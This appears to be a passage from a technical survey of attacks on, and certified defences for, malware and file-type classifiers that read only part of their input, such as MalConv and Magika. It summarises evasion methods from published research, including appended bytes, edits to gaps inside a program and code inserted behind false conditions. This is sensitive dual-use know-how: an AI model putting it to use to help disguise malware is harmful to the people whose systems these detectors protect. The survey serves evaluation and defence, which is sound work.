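An evaluator should limit edits in the unread part if a person will see that part and could stop the attack. In an image-scaling attack, the visible photograph has to look normal, or somebody may refuse to upload it. By contrast, an attacker who adds a violent clip to a video wants people to see it, so Cao and colleagues set a minimum instead of a maximum, requiring the clip to last more than a second and be clearly visible.

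Edits also need a limit if another component reads them. For example, the malware scanner that receives a file after Magika may read the parts that Magika skips. To make a claim about the whole system, the evaluator has to set a separate limit for each component and can leave edits unlimited only at positions that no component reads.

Caps on file size also restrict the attacker. If a service accepts files of up to 10 MB, someone with a 3 MB file can add at most 7 MB, though the cap does not limit replacements. If the cap is no larger than the amount the classifier can read, no part of a file goes unread. The original MalConv would have read every file in full if its users had rejected anything over 2 MB, but that would have meant rejecting 14.2% of the programs in Ember2018.

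### Reading more of the input

Reading more of the input would reduce omission. For video, the gaps between frames must be no longer than the shortest clip that matters. Catching every four-second clip in a one-hour video takes about 900 frames, while Cao and colleagues give 32 as typical for videos of that length. Choosing frames at random would make the gaps harder to predict but no shorter on average. Denser sampling would also not be enough by itself, because LLaVA-Video's results suggest that a model may ignore a clip even after receiving several frames of it.

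#### MalConv without the limit

For malware, Raff and colleagues removed the length limit in 2020 by changing how MalConv is trained. The network applies 128 filters to successive 512-byte stretches of a file and keeps only the strongest response of each filter. At most 128 stretches can therefore influence the result, and storing the responses for the rest wastes memory. The new method has three steps:

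1. Go through the file in overlapping pieces, recording only where each filter responds most strongly.
2. Copy those stretches into a short new sequence.
3. Train on the short sequence in the usual way.

The memory needed now depends on the number of filters, not the length of the file. It fell from 128 GB to 1.1 GB, and the time for one pass through the training data fell from 21.5 hours to 70 minutes.

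Reading whole files barely changed accuracy, which was 91.27% with the limit and 91.14% without it. An evaluator with only these figures would have had no reason to suspect that the older version ignored most of some files. The malware in the collection probably wasn't designed to evade a classifier that reads only 2 MB, and programs often contain plenty of evidence near the beginning. In 2017, Raff and colleagues analyzed the first MalConv and found that about 60% of the stretches it relied on were in the file header. An evaluator has to place malicious content beyond the cut-off to detect the omission. The 2020 accuracy figures don't measure how often the new version would detect such content, because they are for unaltered files.

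With the memory they had saved, the researchers built a larger network that can use information from one part of a file when it judges another. The network's accuracy was 93.29%. This gain came from the new design, which would have been impractical without the memory savings.

Time is still a constraint. Raff and colleagues report that MalConv takes just under 42 milliseconds to process about a million bytes, so the 271 MB file would take around 11 seconds. Holt and Raff recall that in some of their early deployments, more than 100 milliseconds per file was too slow. MalConv would process only 2.4 MB in that time, though the comparison is very rough because the hardware was surely different. Holt and Raff also mention "barriers" to using MalConv in practice but don't explain them.

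Having the classifier read more of its input also gives an attacker more places where edits can affect the classifier's output. Several groups had already evaded MalConv with changes inside the first 2 MB. After extending the part that is read, an evaluator should repeat the search for adversarial examples, since the earlier results may no longer hold.

#### LABELER

A classifier can read more of a file without being slower if its designers also change the model. Nandan, Brautbar and Raff (2026), in *Fast And Accurate Text Content File Type Identification*, present LABELER, a classifier for source code and other text files. It reads the first and last 4 KB of a file, 5.3 times as much input as Magika's 1,536 bytes. It took 1.05 milliseconds per file on one processor core, while Magika took 3.85 milliseconds with no restriction on cores. The researchers attribute the speed to a smaller network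 whose first layers process the two pieces separately.

The ratio of 5.3 is probably too high. It uses the input size of the first Magika model, but the researchers tested version 1.0.1 of the tool. If that version contained the newer model, which receives 2,048 bytes, the ratio is four. LABELER's network also doesn't receive all 8 KB. A program splits the text into words and symbols and keeps at most 512 of these tokens from each piece. In the researchers' example, 29 characters of code become nine tokens. At that rate, 512 tokens cover about 1,650 bytes, or 40% of a 4 KB piece. If the program keeps the first 512 tokens of both pieces, the network doesn't receive the very end of a large file.

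Even within those tokens, some edits leave the network's input unchanged. The program converts capitals to lower case and replaces any word outside a list of 4,096 common ones with the same "unknown" token, so swapping one rare word for another has no effect. This is probably harmless for identifying a programming language, and may even be useful.

The speed test used random bytes, which may take more or less time to split into tokens than real source code. LABELER's average F1 score was 0.98, compared with 0.91 for Magika, but the test files came from the same collections as LABELER's training files, which probably favoured it. The researchers did not test either tool against deliberate edits. In a 3 MB file, LABELER still leaves at least 99.7% of the bytes unread.

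## When the positions read are secret or random

A designer can make a classifier harder to attack by hiding which positions it reads. The system can use one secret set of positions for every input, as the version of Magika with shifted windows did, or draw a new set at random each time an input arrives. The two systems can look identical to someone who submits each file only once.

Suppose an attacker changes 13 bytes without knowing which positions the classifier reads, and there is a 2% chance that it reads at least one of them. If the classifier picks new positions for each submission, every submission of the file has its own 2% chance. If it always reads the same secret positions, it reads a changed byte either every time or never. The 2% then reflects only the attacker's uncertainty about the positions, and resubmitting the same file doesn't give the attacker another chance.

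### What an attacker can learn about a fixed choice

A classifier that reads fixed secret positions $R$ still computes $f(x) = g(x_R)$, so the smallest successful edit lies within those positions, and its size does not grow with the length of the file. An evaluator who knows $R$ should therefore report the read-part fraction as usual and treat the difficulty of discovering $R$ separately.

The adaptive attack on Magika's secret windows learned $R$ from the system's answers. If the secret is where three windows start in a 1 MB file, each start has about a million possibilities, so the secret holds about 60 bits of information. A secret set of 1,536 scattered byte positions holds about 16,600 bits. A yes-or-no answer supplies at most one bit, so learning the whole set takes at least that many queries. But an attacker may need only a dozen or so positions that the classifier reads, so scattering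 the positions helps less than one would expect from these numbers.

When the system draws new positions at random for each file, an attacker has no fixed set to learn. Knowing exactly how the system draws positions doesn't reveal the next draw, as long as the random numbers are unpredictable. A system that restarts its random number generator from the same value for every file in effect uses fixed positions.

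A system could also calculate the positions from the file's contents and a secret key. Identical copies would then get the same positions, so an attacker could not get new ones by resending the file. But changing any byte would produce new positions, even if the classifier never reads that byte.

### The chance of reading a changed unit

Suppose an input has $n$ units, the classifier reads $m$ of them, every set of $m$ positions is equally likely, and the attacker has changed $k$ units. There are $\binom{n}{m}$ possible sets, of which $\binom{n-k}{m}$ avoid all the changed units. The chance that the classifier reads at least one changed unit is therefore

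$$P = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-k}{m}}{\binom{n}{m}}$$

For a file of 1,000,000 bytes and a classifier that reads 1,536 of them, this gives:

| Changed bytes | Share of the file | Chance of reading at least one | Average number read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.0013% | 2.0% | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 14% | 0.15 |
| 451 | 0.045% | 50% | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 78.5% | 1.5 |
| 1,497 | 0.15% | 90% | 2.3 |

An attacker who knew which bytes the first Magika model read could fool it on at least 90% of files with 13 well-chosen bytes. If the model read fresh random positions each time, it would rarely read any of those 13 bytes, and when it did read one, it would usually miss the other twelve. The chance of it reading all 13 is less than one in $10^{36}$.

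The attack can succeed only if the model reads a changed unit, but reading one may not be enough. If the model errs only after reading at least three changed bytes, the attacker has to change about 3,500 bytes for a 90% chance of success, compared with about 1,500 if one is enough.

#### Why the size of the whole input matters again

When $m$ is small compared with $n$, the formula is close to

$$P \approx 1 - e^{-m\,k/n}$$

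With fresh sampling, the attacker's chance of having a changed byte read depends on $k/n$, the whole-input fraction. Adding filler lowers this fraction and makes the attack harder, which it did not do when the positions were fixed. The chance that any of 13 changed bytes is read is 2.0% in a 1 MB file, 0.7% in a 3 MB file and 0.07% in a 30 MB file. For a 90% chance, the attacker has to change about 1,500, 4,500 or 45,000 bytes, which is 0.15% of the file in each case. An evaluator of such a system should report the whole-input fraction together with $m$.

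The same formula applies to small harmful content. If 200 bytes make a 1 MB file malicious, the classifier misses all of them 74% of the time. Adding 9 MB of harmless filler raises that to 97%. Reading fewer units protects the classifier from small edits but also makes it more likely to miss small harmful content.

Random sampling can miss content that regular sampling would catch. The table gives the chance of missing a four-second clip placed at random in a two-minute video of 3,600 frames.

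| Frames read | Evenly spaced | Drawn from the whole video | One drawn from each equal interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 52% | 58% | 49% |
| 32 | 0% | 34% | 14% |

Frames drawn from the whole video tend to bunch together and leave long gaps. Drawing one frame from each interval limits the gaps while keeping the exact positions unpredictable, so it is probably the better choice if both kinds of error matter.

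#### Random windows

File classifiers often read contiguous windows instead of scattered bytes. Suppose the system reads one window of $w$ bytes that starts at a random place. A block of $k$ adjacent changed bytes, if it is not close to either end of the file, overlaps the window with probability

$$\frac{w + k - 1}{n - w + 1}$$

The arrangement of the changes, which makes no difference when the system draws bytes separately, now matters a great deal. These are the chances of reading at least one changed byte in a 1 MB file:

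| Edit | 1,536 separate bytes | One window of 1,536 bytes |
|---|---|---|
| 13 adjacent bytes | 2.0% | 0.16% |
| 1,000 adjacent bytes | 78.5% | 0.25% |
| 1,000 evenly spaced bytes | 78.5% | 100% |

An attacker who changes one byte in every 1,536, or 651 in total, guarantees that the window contains at least one changed byte. But some attacks need several changed bytes to work together, and for those a compact block may be better. A window that overlaps a 13-byte block nearly always contains the whole block, so the chance of reading all 13 bytes is about 0.15%, far above one in $10^{36}$. For a classifier that reads random windows, the evaluator should therefore report how the changes were arranged as well as how many there were.

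#### Repeated submissions

If one submission succeeds with probability $q$ and the system draws new positions each time, the chance of at least one success in $t$ submissions is $1-(1-q)^t$. At $q = 2\%$, 35 submissions give the attacker an even chance and 116 give a 90% chance. A mail service might well accept 116 messages unless the failed attempts lead it to block the sender.

Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, exclude such repetition from their definition of a successful attack. The attacker may submit only one edited version of each original, since slight variations of a single sample could otherwise inflate the success rate. The resulting figure covers only a single attempt, so for a service that allows many, an evaluator should report $q$ and also the chance of success within the allowed number of attempts.

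An average success rate of 2% can also mean either that the attack has a 2% chance of working on every file, or that it always works on 2% of the files and never on the rest. Repeating the attack eventually succeeds in the first case but doesn't help in the second, so the results for individual files matter as well as the average.

### Testing a classifier whose output is random

One run of a random classifier shows very little, so the evaluator has to run it many times on each edited input and report the share of runs in which it errs. Even 100 runs may not be enough. If the classifier errs in none of them, its true error rate on that input could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence, which would be enough for an attacker who can resubmit the input.

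An evaluator should score an edit on fresh draws of the positions, separate from the draws used to find it. Suppose a search tries 1,000 worthless edits, each with a 2% chance of causing an error by luck. About 20 will appear to work. If the evaluator runs those 20 again on fresh draws, they will succeed only about 2% of the time. The evaluator should also run the unedited inputs the same number of times, because a random classifier makes some errors even without an edit.

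The attack also has to account for the randomness. An ordinary gradient attack on a single draw adjusts the bytes that the classifier read, and the next draw will probably skip them. The standard remedy, *Expectation over Transformation*, averages the gradient over many draws at each step, so the search favours edits that work on most draws.

Sharad and colleagues used this method against three defences that randomly alter an image before classification, for example by cropping and rescaling it. They combined it with a technique that substitutes a smooth approximation for any step without a useful gradient. The attacks defeated all three defences, although more randomness forced the attacker to take more steps or make larger changes. Randomness did help against attackers who lacked full knowledge of the classifier and its defence.

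Averaging takes many draws when the classifier reads very little. If it reads 1,536 of a million bytes, a given byte appears in one draw out of 651 on average and has a gradient of zero in the rest. An attack that averages over ten draws would get no gradient for most of the file, so a low success rate might only mean that the attack was too weak. The evaluator should increase the number of draws until the success rate stops rising. The 2017 test of Google's video service with randomly placed frames involved no such search.

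### Certificates from voting over many readings

Reading one random part of the input makes the output unpredictable. If the system instead reads many random parts and takes a vote, the output becomes nearly constant, and one can prove how many changes to the input the system can withstand.

In *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, Levine and Feizi (2019) classify an image in repeated passes. Each pass keeps $m$ randomly chosen pixels and replaces the others with a marker that means "missing". A network trained on such images labels the result, and the system returns the most common label across passes.

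A pass can give a different answer for the edited image only if it includes a changed pixel. The share of passes that do so is the $P$ derived above, so $k$ changes can take away at most that share of the votes. If $p$ is the winning label's share of the votes on the original image, the label is certain to stay the same when

$$p - P > \frac{1}{2}$$

For a classifier with 1,536 bytes of input, the rule gives these requirements:

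| Bytes kept per pass | Vote share needed for 5 changes | For 13 changes | Most changes that any vote can certify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 90% | impossible | 6 |
| 50 | 65% | 85% | 20 |
| 10 | 53% | 58% | 102 |

If each pass reads 150 bytes, 13 changes would affect 74% of the passes, so even a unanimous vote cannot guarantee the result. If each pass reads 50 bytes, they affect 35%. The largest certifiable edit is about $0.69/m$ of the whole input, where $m$ is the number of units kept, so halving $m$ roughly doubles that size. But the network also has to recognise the input from the units kept, and it would probably struggle with ten scattered bytes.

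The results for MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, show this trade-off. The last column is the median number of changed pixels that the certificates cover, counting misclassified images as below zero.

| Pixels kept | Accuracy | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32.3% | none |
| 20 | 90.3% | 3 |
| 45 | 96.7% | 8 |
| 100 | 98.8% | 4 |

On ImageNet photographs, keeping 1,000 of 50,176 pixels gave a median certificate of 16 pixels and an accuracy of 61%, compared with about 76% for an ordinary network. The certificates are conservative. When Levine and Feizi attacked the 45-pixel version on 275 digits, they had to change a median of 31 pixels, although the proof covered only 8.

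Trying every set of pixels would take too long, so the system estimates $p$ from a sample of passes and uses a lower confidence limit. If 91% of 10,000 passes agree, the limit is about 90.5%, just enough to certify five changes in the 150-byte example. With the same agreement over 100 passes, the limit is about 85%, which is too low.

Levine and Feizi used 10,000 passes for most predictions. That many passes would take Magika about ten seconds per file at the roughly 1,000 files per second that Google reports, while Magika's designers were aiming for 10 milliseconds.

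Voting also changes how much of the input counts as read. A pass that keeps 50 of 1,536 bytes reads 3% of the input, but after 1,000 passes the chance that the system has never read a given byte is less than one in $10^{14}$. In practice, the system as a whole reads everything. However, the network classifies only 50 bytes at a time, so it may miss a pattern that depends on many bytes at once.

### Voting over chunks of a program

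Scattered bytes make little sense as program code, and attackers often put their changes in one place. Two groups have therefore built malware detectors that divide a file into contiguous pieces, classify each piece once and take a majority vote. Because these detectors draw nothing at random, their certificates involve no sampling error.

Suppose each piece is $w$ bytes long and an attacker replaces one block of $p$ adjacent bytes. The block can touch at most

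$$\Delta = \left\lceil \frac{p}{w} \right\rceil + 1$$

pieces. Each of these may switch from "malicious" to "benign", which reduces the lead by two votes. The output cannot change if malicious votes lead by at least $2\Delta$, with ties counting as malicious.

Saha, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *DRSM*, applied this to MalConv, the detector that reads up to 2 MB of a Windows program. They split those 2 MB into 4 to 24 windows.

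| Windows | Accuracy on unedited files | Certified accuracy | Size of edit covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (MalConv) | 98.6% | – | – |
| 4 | 98.2% | 12.2% | 200 KB |
| 8 | 97.8% | 40.9% | 250 KB |
| 16 | 93.3% | 31.8% | 240 KB |
| 24 | 90.2% | 45.1% | 240 KB |

*Certified accuracy* is the share of files that the detector classifies correctly with the guarantee holding. The highest figure Saha and colleagues give is 54%, for 24 windows, but it covers edits of only 80 KB. They compare the versions by the number of windows an edit can touch, so versions with smaller windows are tested against smaller edits. The table here uses edits of roughly equal size where possible. The version with four windows does badly because an edit can touch two of them, so only a unanimous vote for "malicious" is safe, and no benign file can receive a certificate.

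*Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (Gibert, Le and colleagues, 2024) uses much smaller chunks, from 512 to 4,096 bytes, and varies their number with the file's length. With MalConv and 512-byte chunks, accuracy was 96.1%, compared with 97.0% without voting. Certified accuracy was 93.5% for a block covering 10% of the file, 80.5% for 30%, and zero for 50%, where the attacker controls half of the votes.

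These figures are far better than those of Saha and colleagues, but Gibert and colleagues used different data and left out files above 1 MB. Padding may also explain part of the gap. Saha and colleagues extend every short file to 2 MB, so most of the 24 windows of a 300 KB program would contain only padding.

#### Insertions and scattered changes

An insertion shifts everything after it across chunk boundaries, so it can change every later vote. To prevent this, Gibert and colleagues first pad the header and each section of the program to a whole number of chunks. Material inserted between sections then adds new chunks without changing the existing ones. An added chunk can reduce the correct label's lead by only one vote, rather than the two possible when an existing chunk changes, so the guarantees are stronger. With 512-byte chunks, certified accuracy was 85.6% when the added material was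 half as long as the original file.

Saha and colleagues say their guarantee covers added bytes, but they have no comparable step, so the guarantee probably holds for replaced bytes and not for bytes inserted in the middle of a file. In their tests, an attack that lengthens the file's header succeeded against 78% of malicious files when the classifier used eight windows, and against 2% when it used sixteen.

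Chunk voting is much weaker against scattered changes than against changes in one contiguous block. A 1 MB file has 1,954 chunks of 512 bytes, and a unanimous "malicious" vote still holds if 977 of them flip. An attacker limited to one block would have to replace about half of the file to change the result. In the worst case, where one byte is enough to flip a chunk, an attacker who spreads the changes out needs only 978 bytes, or 0.1% of the file. A certificate for "10% of the file" should therefore specify that the changes are in one block.

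### Random deletion

Huang and colleagues designed RS-Del to cover changes anywhere in a file, including insertions and deletions. In each pass, RS-Del deletes each byte with the same probability $p_{\text{del}}$, closes the gaps, and gives the remaining bytes to the classifier. If a pass deletes all the bytes that an attacker inserted, the classifier receives a sequence that it could also have received from the original file. RS-Del can certify robustness measured by edit distance because the positions of the remaining bytes don't matter.

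The chance that a pass deletes all of $r$ particular bytes is $p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$. If $\mu$ is the winning label's vote share, and both labels need a simple majority, the output cannot change as long as

$$\mu - (1 - p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}) \ge \frac{1}{2}$$

This is almost the same rule as for randomized ablation, but the proof is harder because the original and the edited file can differ in length. Solving for $r$ gives the certified radius

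$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(3/2 - \mu)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor$$

The table gives results for MalConv on one of the two malware collections used. The last column is the radius a unanimous vote would give.

| Share of bytes deleted | Accuracy | Median certified radius | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 98.9% | – | – |
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 bytes | 6 bytes |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 bytes | 68 bytes |
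| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 bytes | 138 bytes |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 bytes | 692 bytes |

The median is at or just below the maximum every time, so the votes must be nearly unanimous for at least half of the files. This means the deletion rate limits these certificates, rather than the model's uncertainty. A median of 137 bytes is about 0.06% of a file. On the second collection, deleting 99% of the bytes reduced accuracy from 98.9% to 86.9%, so the good results may not carry over to other data.

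RS-Del has a certified accuracy of 91% at a radius of 128 bytes. Gibert and colleagues object that this radius is far too small because practical attacks add thousands of bytes, which is a fair criticism of the guarantee. To put 128 bytes in perspective, Huang and colleagues ran a set of rules for YARA, a widely used tool that searches files for known patterns, and found that 83% of the matches were each triggered by fewer than 128 bytes.

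The direct comparison between the two methods is less convincing. When Gibert and colleagues added 10,000 bytes to malicious files, their chunk voter detected 95.8% of them and RS-Del detected 73.8%. They set RS-Del to delete 3% of the bytes and state that this follows the original paper, but the deletion rates in that paper run from 90% to 99.9%. One of its settings deletes 97% of the bytes and keeps 3%, so they may have confused the share kept with the share deleted. At a deletion rate of 3%, RS-Del's largest possible certified radius is zero.

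### Certified methods from 2025 and 2026

A fixed deletion rate gives a 10 KB file and a 10 MB file the same maximum radius. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) instead raises the rate as the input gets longer. For an input of $n$ units, the main version deletes a share of $1 - c/n$, or a set minimum if that is higher, so each pass keeps about $c$ units of a long input. The maximum radius then grows roughly in proportion to $n$. The proof has to account for the change in deletion rate that an insertion causes.

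Compared with earlier certified methods, the adaptive methods increased the mean certified radius by over 50% on average in four text-classification tasks, including spam and unreliable news, and lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points. The paper also reports that the median number of texts covered by a certificate rose by up to 30 orders of magnitude. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, allowing one more edit to a text of a few hundred tokens multiplies the number of possible texts by millions, so 30 orders of magnitude may mean only about five more edits. AdaptDel has not been tested on malware in the way RS-Del was, though it seems well suited to long and variable files.

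Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, vote over features instead of bytes. They describe each Windows program by 2,381 numbers, such as byte frequencies and header values, and sort these into groups of about 50. In each of 50 passes, they set a random 20% of the groups to zero and add noise to some of the remaining features.

Their certificate covers changes to the features. These changes are hard to translate into bytes, because adding one block of data to a file can alter many features. If each pass removed 20% of the groups, any one group would still appear in 80% of the passes, so Levine and Feizi's rule could not certify a change to even one group. The guarantee would need a further argument or a narrower set of permitted changes.

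For training, Giri and colleagues create altered copies of malicious programs but leave the benign ones whole, so the classifier could learn to treat missing groups as a sign of malware. An evaluator should check how many benign programs the classifier flags when it votes.

### Certified outputs that should have changed

Certificates from voting have the same weakness as the certificate that Tramèr and colleagues tested on handwritten digits, in that they hold even for edits that change the correct label. Suppose all 1,954 chunks of a harmless 1 MB program vote "benign", and someone inserts 100 KB of malicious code between two sections. About 200 chunks may now vote "malicious", but the output remains "benign", as the certificate guarantees. The classifier has mislabeled a harmful file, although this is not strictly an omission because it did read the malicious code.

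A classifier can also ignore part of its input entirely. The detector of Saha and colleagues discards everything after the first 2 MB before the vote, so malicious code beyond that point doesn't affect the vote, and the certificate remains valid.

Huang and colleagues regard robustness as less important for benign files, because attackers have little reason to make a harmless program look malicious. This reasoning holds for attackers who disguise malware, but an attacker who adds malicious code to a harmless program benefits from a strong "benign" certificate. Adjusting the voting thresholds can help, because requiring fewer votes for "malicious" reduces the radius for benign files. The same adjustment increased the median radius for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes without losing accuracy.

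Flagging a file whenever any chunk looks malicious would catch more inserted code but cause many false alarms. If each chunk had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of a false alarm, the detector would flag 86% of harmless 1 MB programs. A more practical test is to insert working malicious code of realistic sizes into benign programs and count how many the detector still labels "benign". Where the code fits within the certified radius, the detector is certain to miss it, so the share of benign files with a radius that large is a lower limit on the detector's miss rate.

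## Stating the attacker's limits and reporting the result

Change counts, fractions and certified radii all describe the size of an edit. Evaluators usually report size to show how hard an attack was, but malware researchers doubt that size and difficulty are closely related.

### Whether changed bytes cost the attacker anything

Nasr and colleagues measured edits in bytes throughout their tests of Magika, but they argue that the number of bytes doesn't reflect how visible an edit is or how much work it took. Writers of polymorphic malware already give every copy of a program different bytes, for example by encrypting it, without changing the harm it does. A larger edit also isn't necessarily easier to notice, since a web page looks the same whether someone has changed ten bytes in a hidden comment or a hundred.

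The researchers still report the number of bytes changed, both to compare defences and because earlier studies found malware classifiers easier to evade when the attacker changed a larger share of the file, so a classifier that a very small edit can evade must be weak. Both reasons concern the classifier rather than the attacker, and the researchers acknowledge that a motivated attacker could change more bytes.

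Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) are more critical in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They find it implausible that malware authors would start from a randomly chosen malicious file and limit themselves to a few changes. In their view, a malware classifier that makes mistakes can still be useful if it relies on features that are hard to alter. By this argument, an evaluator should consider how hard each change is to make, which matters more than the number of changes.

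Song, Li and colleagues (2020), in *MAB-MALWARE*, agree that malware authors have no need to keep edits small, but give three reasons for an evaluator to do so. A minimal edit shows which changes were essential and might work on other files, shows what the classifier was relying on, and is less likely to break the program. Their software finds any combination of changes that evades a detector, then removes each change in turn or replaces it with a smaller one, and checks whether the file still evades detection.

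One study tested two machine-learning detectors, MalConv and EMBER, and three commercial antivirus products. The detectors ranked differently by smallest successful edit than by evasion rate. Out of 1,000 files, changing a single byte got 33 past one antivirus product, 32 past another and three past the third. The machine-learning detectors were not vulnerable to such small edits. But with larger edits, the attack evaded MalConv for 97.7% of the files it had originally detected and EMBER for 74.4%, compared with 32% to 48% for the commercial products.

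Antivirus products may recognise known malware by a hash, a number calculated from a file's contents. Changing one byte alters the hash, so it can be enough to evade detection. An evaluator who reported only the smallest successful edit would rank the commercial products last, although they stopped the most files. The byte count helps explain why a detector failed, but it is a poor substitute for the attack's success rate.

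### Limits that apply to real files and images

If size doesn't restrict the attacker, the evaluation needs some other restriction. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five situations, according to what the attacker must submit:

- A version of a given input that nobody can tell from the original.
- A version that keeps the original content, however visible the changes. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally can crop the picture, because the viewers will put up with it.
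- Any input that looks genuine to a person.
- Any input that carries a particular payload, such as an advertisement in a spam email or working malicious code.
- Anything at all, as when a thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that recognises faces.

The researchers looked for a real system whose attackers would need the first of these, but as of 2018 they had not found a convincing one. Yet most research on defences came closest to this case, because it took a random input and allowed only a small change.

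They also showed that a defence against small changes may fail under one of the other rules. They tested a handwritten-digit network that nobody had yet broken within its intended limit, a change of 0.3 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. The attacker could change the background by any amount but could not alter the digit or the pixels next to it. The digits were still easy to read, but the network got every one wrong. Drawing a random line across the image also worked well, taking a median of six attempts and requiring no knowledge of the model.

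For software and other objects with a structure of their own, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, propose that every study state four things:

1. The transformations available to the attacker, such as adding code but not removing it.
2. The behaviour that must stay the same, and the tests for it. No general method can decide whether two programs are equivalent, so the claim is only as good as the tests.
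3. Whether the result must look plausible to a person who inspects it.
4. The automatic processing that the edit must survive, such as image compression or the removal of unused code.

The first and last items need particular care when a classifier reads only part of its input. An attacker who is allowed to insert material may be able to push the original contents out of the part the classifier reads. If the system deletes data from the end of a file before the classifier runs, an attack that depends on appended bytes will fail.

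Pierazzi and colleagues followed these rules in an attack on two classifiers of Android apps. They copied pieces of code from harmless apps into malicious ones, behind conditions that were always false, so the copied code never ran. They wrote the conditions to make it hard for automatic analysis to detect that the code was unused. As a basic check, they installed and started each altered app on an emulator, a program that imitates a phone.

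They consider a limit on the number of changed features less relevant to attacks on real objects, perhaps partly because the attacker cannot fully control it. The classifiers they attacked describe an app by the presence or absence of features such as permissions and web addresses. Adding code to obtain one desired feature usually brings in others that the code needs to be valid.

### Positions that are both read and editable

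With a partial reader, the attacker's options depend on how many positions the classifier reads and the attacker can also edit. This number is $|R \cap E|$, where $R$ is the set of positions read and $E$ is the set of editable positions. It can differ greatly between files even when the evaluator sets the same limit on changes. With five usable positions, there are about 170 million ways to change three bytes. With 464, the minimum in Magika's first window for a typical "parasite" format, there are about $3 \times 10^{14}$.

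An attacker who may append data gains further positions, but only if the classifier has room to read them. For a classifier that reads the first $d$ bytes, a file of $k$ bytes leaves room for

$$\max(0,\ d-k)$$

more. Two early studies of MalConv, the detector that reads the start of a Windows program up to a limit, show how much this affects the results.

#### Appending bytes to malware

In *Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2018), Kolosnjaji, Demontis and colleagues added up to 10,000 bytes to the end of each of 200 malicious programs. Bytes added there don't normally affect how a Windows program runs. Their copy of MalConv read 1,000,000 bytes and filled any remaining space with zeros. When the attack used gradients to choose the added bytes, 60% of the programs evaded detection, but random bytes had little effect.

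The researchers describe the edit as less than 1% of the bytes in each program, but that figure is too low when they add the full 10,000 bytes. They chose only programs of up to 990,000 bytes to leave room for the addition, so it made up at least 1% of every finished file. If the original program were 100,000 bytes, the addition would make up about 9% of the finished file. They seem to have divided by the size of the model's input, including the zeros that fill the unused space, but even then 10,000 bytes is exactly 1%.

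Suciu, Coull and Johns (2018) found in *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection* that 13% of a random sample of 200 malicious programs were larger than the 2 MB that the original MalConv reads. Appending bytes to these files cannot change their classification, because everything the attacker adds lies beyond the cut-off.

They then attacked three copies of MalConv trained on different amounts of data. For each copy, they selected 400 malicious programs that it had detected, again smaller than 990,000 bytes. The attack appended random bytes to each program and used the gradient to adjust them all in a single step. The table gives the share of programs that evaded detection.

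| Bytes appended | Model trained on a set of 8,598 programs | 900,000 programs | 12.5 million programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1% | 13% | 13% |
| 2,000 | 2% | 18% | 30% |
| 5,000 | 2% | 26% | 52% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 33% | 71% |

The 71% success rate applies only to files with room for the addition. If 13% of all malware is too large for the addition and the attack works equally well on the rest, the overall success rate is about 62%.

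The model with the least training data looks the safest, but it was also the least accurate on new files (73%, compared with 89% for the model with the most). Suciu and colleagues think its gradients contained too little information for a single-step attack, and suggest recalculating the gradient after each change would work better. The low figures therefore probably reflect a weak attack. They also repeated the attack of Kolosnjaji and colleagues but got no files past the detector. Their copy used a special padding symbol instead of zeros, which may explain the difference.

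These two attacks also show that a byte count is an unreliable measure of effort. The method of Kolosnjaji and colleagues adjusts each appended byte separately, up to 20 times, so 10,000 bytes can take 200,000 gradient calculations. The single-step method needs only one calculation, whether for 500 bytes or 10,000. The byte count therefore roughly tracks computing time for the first attack but is almost unrelated to it for the second.

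#### Unused space inside a program

Suciu and colleagues also tried editing bytes already in the file. Compilers leave gaps between the sections of a Windows program, and an attacker can usually overwrite these without changing how the program runs. The test files had about 2,000 such bytes on average. The files were below MalConv's limit, so it read all of these bytes, and their count directly measures $|R \cap E|$ for an attacker who may edit only the gaps.

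Against the model trained on the most data, changing about 1,000 of these bytes let 27% of files evade detection, compared with around 20% for the same number of appended bytes. Suciu and colleagues attribute the difference to the way MalConv processes bytes in stretches of 500. A changed byte in a gap works together with the original bytes around it, while an appended stretch has to work alone.

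Attacks that changed only the gaps succeeded at most 28% of the time. Appending reached 71%, mostly because it allowed far more changes. An evaluator who tested only the gaps would have greatly underestimated an attacker who can also append.

The number of usable positions depends on which transformations the attacker may make. An attacker who may add a section or enlarge a header can create positions that the original file did not have. Some positions also accept only certain values, such as printable letters. It makes sense to report the median and lowest number of usable positions, along with the transformations the evaluator assumed.

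### Other costs

An attacker with a program that edits files automatically may need only a little more computing to change 50 bytes instead of five. Other resources are often harder to obtain, and an evaluator should report each in its own units.

One limit is the number of queries an attacker can make. Song and colleagues report that some commercial products took minutes to return a result for a single file, so an attack that needs thousands of results would be slow. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a social media site might ban a user after the first forbidden upload. An attack that needs six attempts would be practical against a model on the attacker's own computer but perhaps not against such a site.

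An attacker who doesn't have the real model may have to train substitutes. In the tests of Magika with secret reading positions, going from one substitute to 4,096 changed the attacker's budget far more than a few extra bytes would have. The number of substitutes, their training data and the computing time therefore belong in the report.

File growth matters if a service limits upload size or if an unusually large file attracts attention. The attacker may also have to avoid other suspicious changes. Pierazzi and colleagues found that their attack tended to add too many permissions, so they allowed each borrowed piece of code to add at most one permission, and none that Android classifies as dangerous.

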